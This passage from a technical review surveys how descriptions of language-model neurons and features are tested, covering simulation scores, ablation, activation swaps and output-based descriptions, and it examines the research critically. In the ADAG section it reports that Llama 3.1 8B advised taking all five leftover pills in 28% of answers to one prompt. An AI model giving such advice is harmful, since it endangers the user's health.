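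Chen proposes reporting two baselines beside every score: the best score that any rule can reach on the same examples without the description, and the score after shuffling the descriptions so that each feature gets one written for another feature. On the ordinary text, Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best fixed-position rule scored 0.015, so Jev's score must have come from the real descriptions. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Such tests take little work, and they would have revealed the problem in the older data.

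Chen also recommends cutting excerpts at random points, giving correct and incorrect examples the same pattern of marks, and reporting a separate score for how well the simulator finds the right tokens within an excerpt. That score can change the conclusion of a comparison. On OpenAI's data, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of that came from predicting which excerpts were active and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens in them.

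### Features with a second meaning

A description can also score well while leaving out half of what the feature responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no activations. In such a sample, a checker that always answers "not active" is right every time, and "mentions Socrates" gets a perfect score.

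Adding top-activating excerpts helps only if both meanings appear among them. If Los Angeles accounts for 10% of the activations in the test, the description "mentions Socrates" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, and its correlation is still about 0.95. If Los Angeles activates the feature less strongly and none of the top excerpts mention it, the score can be 1.

Zhang and Wang propose a different test. Each question uses three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range. A language model reads the description and ranks the texts by how strongly they should activate the feature. The score is the share of questions for which the model gets the whole order right. Random guessing would get it right one time in six.

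The ranking test detects mistakes that yes-or-no tests miss. For each of 80 artificial features, the researchers compared the correct description with one that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. It scored higher for 67 on a test that predicted activation levels, and for at most 22 on the yes-or-no tests.

They then tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders and grouped the features by their share of the total activation. For the quarter with the largest share, the model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The features that matter most in an analysis of the network were therefore slightly harder to describe, although the difference was unclear in two of the seven types of autoencoder.

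A failed ranking may come from a poor description rather than a second meaning. To tell these causes apart, Zhang and Wang trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data in which they knew every concept. In these autoencoders too, the features with the largest share of activation were less likely to respond to only one concept. This supports their interpretation, though artificial data may not resemble the activations of a real language model. They recommend reporting scores separately for the features that contribute most, because an average over all features gives a rarely active feature the same weight as one that affects nearly every text.

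### From a neuron to a hypothesis about data

The quality of a neuron's description also matters when researchers use the description as a hypothesis about a dataset, as Movva and colleagues do with HypotheSAEs. They prove that the description separates outcomes at least as well as the neuron does, minus an infidelity term. That term is a fraction whose numerator is 1 minus the lower of the description's precision and recall. Its denominator is the lower of two probabilities, that the neuron is inactive and that the description doesn't apply.

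Suppose headlines that activate a neuron get clicks 30 percentage points more often than others, a separation of 0.30. The description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. The neuron is inactive on 95% of headlines, and the concept is absent from at least 95%. The infidelity term is then (1 − 0.8) / 0.95 = 0.21, so the description is guaranteed to separate the outcomes by at least 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. Even though the description is fairly accurate, it could lose more than two thirds of the neuron's separation.

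A simulation score can't replace precision and recall in this calculation. If the neuron is treated as either active or inactive, and the concept as either present or absent, the description above has a correlation of 0.84 with the neuron, and so does a broader description with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.72. But the broader description has an infidelity term of 0.30, which leaves no guarantee.

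Detection scores can be even more misleading, because the tests contain a far higher share of activating texts than ordinary data do. Suppose a checker using the description accepts 80% of the headlines that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 0.875, and its precision is 0.94 in a test with equal numbers of each. If only 5% of ordinary headlines activate the neuron, its precision on them is 0.46, meaning that most of the headlines it accepts don't activate the neuron. The infidelity term rises to about 0.60, twice the separation by the neuron.

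Even without a guarantee, the description may predict clicks, perhaps better than the neuron does, but only a direct test on held-out headlines can show whether it does.

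## Tests that change the input or the model

A description can match every text in a dataset, or every activation of a neuron, and still name a feature that only correlates with the one that matters. For example, in the accounts of happy moments that Zhong and colleagues studied, women may have mentioned family more often than men only because they mentioned people in general more often.

Suppose that 60% of women's accounts and 48% of men's mention another person, and that two thirds of those accounts mention family, whoever wrote them. Then 40% of women's accounts and 32% of men's mention family, so V is 0.08, the same as in the real data. But among accounts that mention another person, women and men mention family equally often. Researchers could check this rival explanation on the existing texts, but only because someone thought of it. Another might be that more of the women lived with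 their children. Changing one thing and keeping everything else the same tests against all such explanations at once, including those nobody has thought of.

### Ten messages with and without links

Zhong and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2022. They gave their system a popular dataset of text messages, some of them spam, and it produced the description "has a higher number of hyperlinks" for the spam. They wanted to know whether a spam filter trained on these messages would rely on the links. Their filter, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large language model, correctly classified 99% of messages from the same dataset. This accuracy could not show whether the filter relied on links, because links also indicate spam in the test messages.

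The team then gave the filter ten messages from their own research correspondence, all with links. The filter classified all ten as spam, but classified them as legitimate when the team removed the links.

Since nothing else in the messages changed, removing the links must have changed the filter's decision in these ten cases. But ten messages are too few to support the paper's broader statement that models trained on this dataset always treat hyperlinks as spam. If links decided the outcome for only 74% of such messages, all ten decisions would still change in about 5% of such tests. That calculation also assumes a random sample, whereas these ten messages came from one research group and probably had little in common with ordinary text messages.

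The test also does not show how the filter handles real spam, which may contain enough other clues that removing the link makes no difference. The filter may also react to any long string of letters and slashes, rather than to links specifically. Replacing each link with a meaningless string of the same length would test that.

Even so, the ten messages provided evidence the system's own check could not provide, because the verifier had trouble with hyperlinks. The team credited the much larger proposer with finding this difference.

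### One neuron with three meanings

For a neuron, the simplest change is to run different texts through the network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google did this with BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket.

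Each of these patterns would probably hold on new sentences from the same source, so ordinary held-out data would not reveal the problem. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

They also looked at random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was randomly chosen or contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or direction. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role, since arbitrary mixtures produce one about as often.

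Much of this happens because BERT represents similar sentences by similar vectors. The ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, much as the ten northernmost towns in a country tend to have similar weather. Different datasets occupy different regions of the vector space, so what the furthest sentences have in common varies from one dataset to another.

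Some directions in BERT did have a more general meaning. The researchers sorted sentences by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four datasets at once for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most patterns in one dataset therefore did not carry over to the others.

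### Replacing a neuron's activations with simulated ones

A simulation score counts every error in the predicted activations, whether or not it matters to the network. Ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues also tried in their 2023 work at OpenAI, measures how much the errors matter. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure:

1. Run the network normally and record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
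2. Run it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measure how far the probabilities move.
3. Run it a third time with the activations replaced by the neuron's average, and measure the same thing.

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

If using the average changes the probabilities by 0.05 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.02, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a description no more useful than the average scores 0.

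Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because the network has to run again for every neuron. The OpenAI team found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and mostly used it instead. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) also found a clear, though quadratic, relationship between the two scores in an image classifier. Their best descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations but an average ablation score of only 0.07. The best earlier method scored 0.19 and 0.02.

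A short calculation suggests why the second number is so much smaller. Predictions with a correlation of r, once scaled correctly, leave errors that are typically √(1 − r²) times as large as those from always predicting the average. Oikarinen and Weng measured the change in the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. If that change is proportional to the error in the activation, then

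ablation score ≈ 1 − √(1 − r²)

This formula gives 0.07 for a correlation of 0.38 and 0.02 for 0.19, as in the study. For a correlation of 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered a neuron well explained, it gives an ablation score of 0.4. OpenAI's measure of change grows roughly with the square of small errors, so the score under that measure would be r², or 0.64. Correlation is therefore a fair way to rank descriptions, but it overstates how well they reproduce a neuron's effect.

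Oikarinen and Weng also measured which images account for a neuron's effect by setting each neuron to zero and recording how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for an average of 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. A description based only on the top images would therefore leave out most of what a typical neuron does. For example, it would leave out dogs for one neuron that responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, less strongly, to dogs.

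### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

Even a perfect ablation score would not show what a neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on periods might make the network capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The description "activates on periods" would be equally accurate in both cases, and a simulator could use it to reproduce the activations equally well.

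Testing a description's claim about a neuron's role requires a task in which that role would change the answer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Jing Huang and colleagues, used such tasks to check GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The audit began with an observational test of 300 neurons, chosen at random from those whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences. The researchers also collected other texts that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the description. On average, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years responded to 1959 in one sentence but not to 2003 in another. Within this top group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were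 not more accurate.

The intervention test used pairs of prompts. Suppose the network completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's value on the first prompt and insert it while the network processes the second. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons. For each concept, they compared the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions of it, randomly chosen neurons, and neurons whose activations distinguished the relevant words from other words in the test prompts.

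The neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as the random ones. They did better only for numbers, where they were still far behind the neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect, so some neurons did have a causal role, but choosing by description mostly missed them. The comparison somewhat favors choosing by activation, because that method used the test prompts themselves.

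The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This counts against the descriptions, and also against using single neurons to explain the model. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained to detect a described concept reached an F1 of 0.73 using 16 neurons with similar descriptions, and 0.69 using 16 random neurons. Information about a concept can be present in much of a layer, even in neurons that do little with it.

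A successful swap is much more informative than a failed one, because a neuron unrelated to the year is unlikely to produce exactly the right new year by chance. If the swap fails, the neuron may still have a role in a task that nobody tried.

### Descriptions of what a feature does

Another approach is to base the description on the feature's effects from the start. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

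Two methods for finding a feature's effects take little compute. One multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal vectors into scores for possible next tokens. This shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. The other amplifies the feature on a few texts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

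To test whether a description fits a feature's inputs, the researchers had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. To test whether it fits the feature's outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, and guessing would be right one time in three.

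Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that descriptions that scored better on several input tests tended to do worse on an intervention test.

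As in the FIND benchmark, a vague description can pass the output test if the wrong options are very different from the right one. A harder test would use features with similar effects as the wrong options.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the description of effects was more general. For another 23, each description covered a different part of the feature's role, and for the remaining 13, the two had no clear connection. A description can therefore pass both tests and still leave out part of what a feature does.

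A feature's effects on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Many features look "dead" because no text in a large dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new inputs from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the network and 9% in another. As with neuron 221, whether these features seemed dead depended on the dataset.

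### Scoring the input side and the output side

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) applies the same distinction to attribution graphs, which trace one output of a model back to the neurons that contributed to it. It groups neurons with similar roles and writes two descriptions of each group. One covers the words in the prompt that made the group active, and the other the possible next words that the group made more or less likely. Each description gets its own score, computed the same way as a simulation score.

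One test of the descriptions used eight groups of neurons that people had already identified in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons help the model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the system's scored 0.77 and 0.81. The system had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same score. Input and output scores can also differ widely for the same group. For the group labeled "state", the expert scored 0.93 on inputs but only 0.48 on outputs.

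The researchers then changed the activations. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, much as one would expect from the label. Switching off most other groups made little difference.

A second experiment gave less clear results. In one prompt, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers when the researchers switched off a group of neurons or doubled its activations. The correlation column is based on about 150 variants of the prompt. A positive correlation means the group contributed more on variants that led to harmful advice more often.

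| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

When switched off, the first two groups had the effects their correlations predicted, but the other three had the opposite effects. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, and it contributed more on prompts that led to less harmful advice. Its label and correlation both suggest that switching it off would increase harmful advice, but the harmful advice disappeared. Arora and colleagues suggest that "urgent medication reminders", which showed the same reversal, may be responsible for following instructions in general.

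A description can also be a direct prediction of what an intervention will do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains models to predict, for example, whether the answer to "Paris is the capital of" will change if an activation is replaced with one from "Rome is the capital of", and what the new answer will be. Running the experiment shows whether the prediction is right, so nobody has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. But each prediction covers only one prompt, whereas a phrase such as "names of cities" is supposed to apply to any text.

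### When the change itself misleads

An intervention is informative only if it changes its target and leaves the rest of the model working normally. Switching off "pills safety redirect" raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Since 88% of the answers were harmful, at least two thirds were both harmful and coherent, so the main result still holds. If the effect had been smaller, it would be hard to tell whether the neurons had a specific role or the researchers had just damaged the model.

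Doubling an activation or setting it to zero can put a network in a state that no real text would produce. Swapping in a value from another prompt is less disruptive, but the resulting combination of activations may still be unnatural. In the test with years, one neuron has its value for 2000 while thousands of others still have their values for 2023. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may be irrelevant, or the others may have outweighed it.

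Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the strength of each intervention so that every feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. The random features then served as a control, because any effect that came simply from disturbing the model should appear with them too. The researchers still describe their output test as fairly noisy.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret interventions on directions instead of single neurons. Some methods search for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when researchers swap values along it. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a search can produce an "interpretability illusion", a direction that changes the output but isn't what the model normally uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object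 that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under that definition, and that the examples found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The two groups disagree partly about what a successful intervention proves, so more experiments alone may not settle the dispute.

### Differences that nobody can rerun

Interventions suit models because researchers can run a model twice on inputs that differ in one respect. Of the 675 problems in OpenD5, 131 come from machine learning, and some would allow such a test. For example, Zhong and colleagues took texts that only one of two models had classified correctly and compared them with texts that only the other model had classified correctly. They found that informal language was more common in one group. Rewriting the informal texts in a formal style, without changing their meaning, would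 show whether the style had caused the errors.

When the data come from people, researchers can sometimes change the question or the material. For example, women might mention family more often in their happy moments only because they mention people more often in general. To test this, researchers could ask new participants to describe a happy moment that involved another person. If the explanation is right, the difference in how often women and men mention family should disappear. To test whether surprise makes people click on a headline, an editor could write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

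Such experiments are impossible for most historical collections. The 2023 system found that Barack Obama's speeches on immigration more often argued for fair treatment of immigrants, while Donald Trump's more often referred to illegal immigrants as criminals. Researchers can delete the references to criminals and see whether a classifier still recognizes a speech as Trump's, but that would test what the classifier uses, not why Trump included them. The audience, the year and events in the news may also have influenced him, and nobody can give the same speech again under another president. A historian who only wants to know how the speeches differ can measure V on held-out speeches and doesn't need an experiment.
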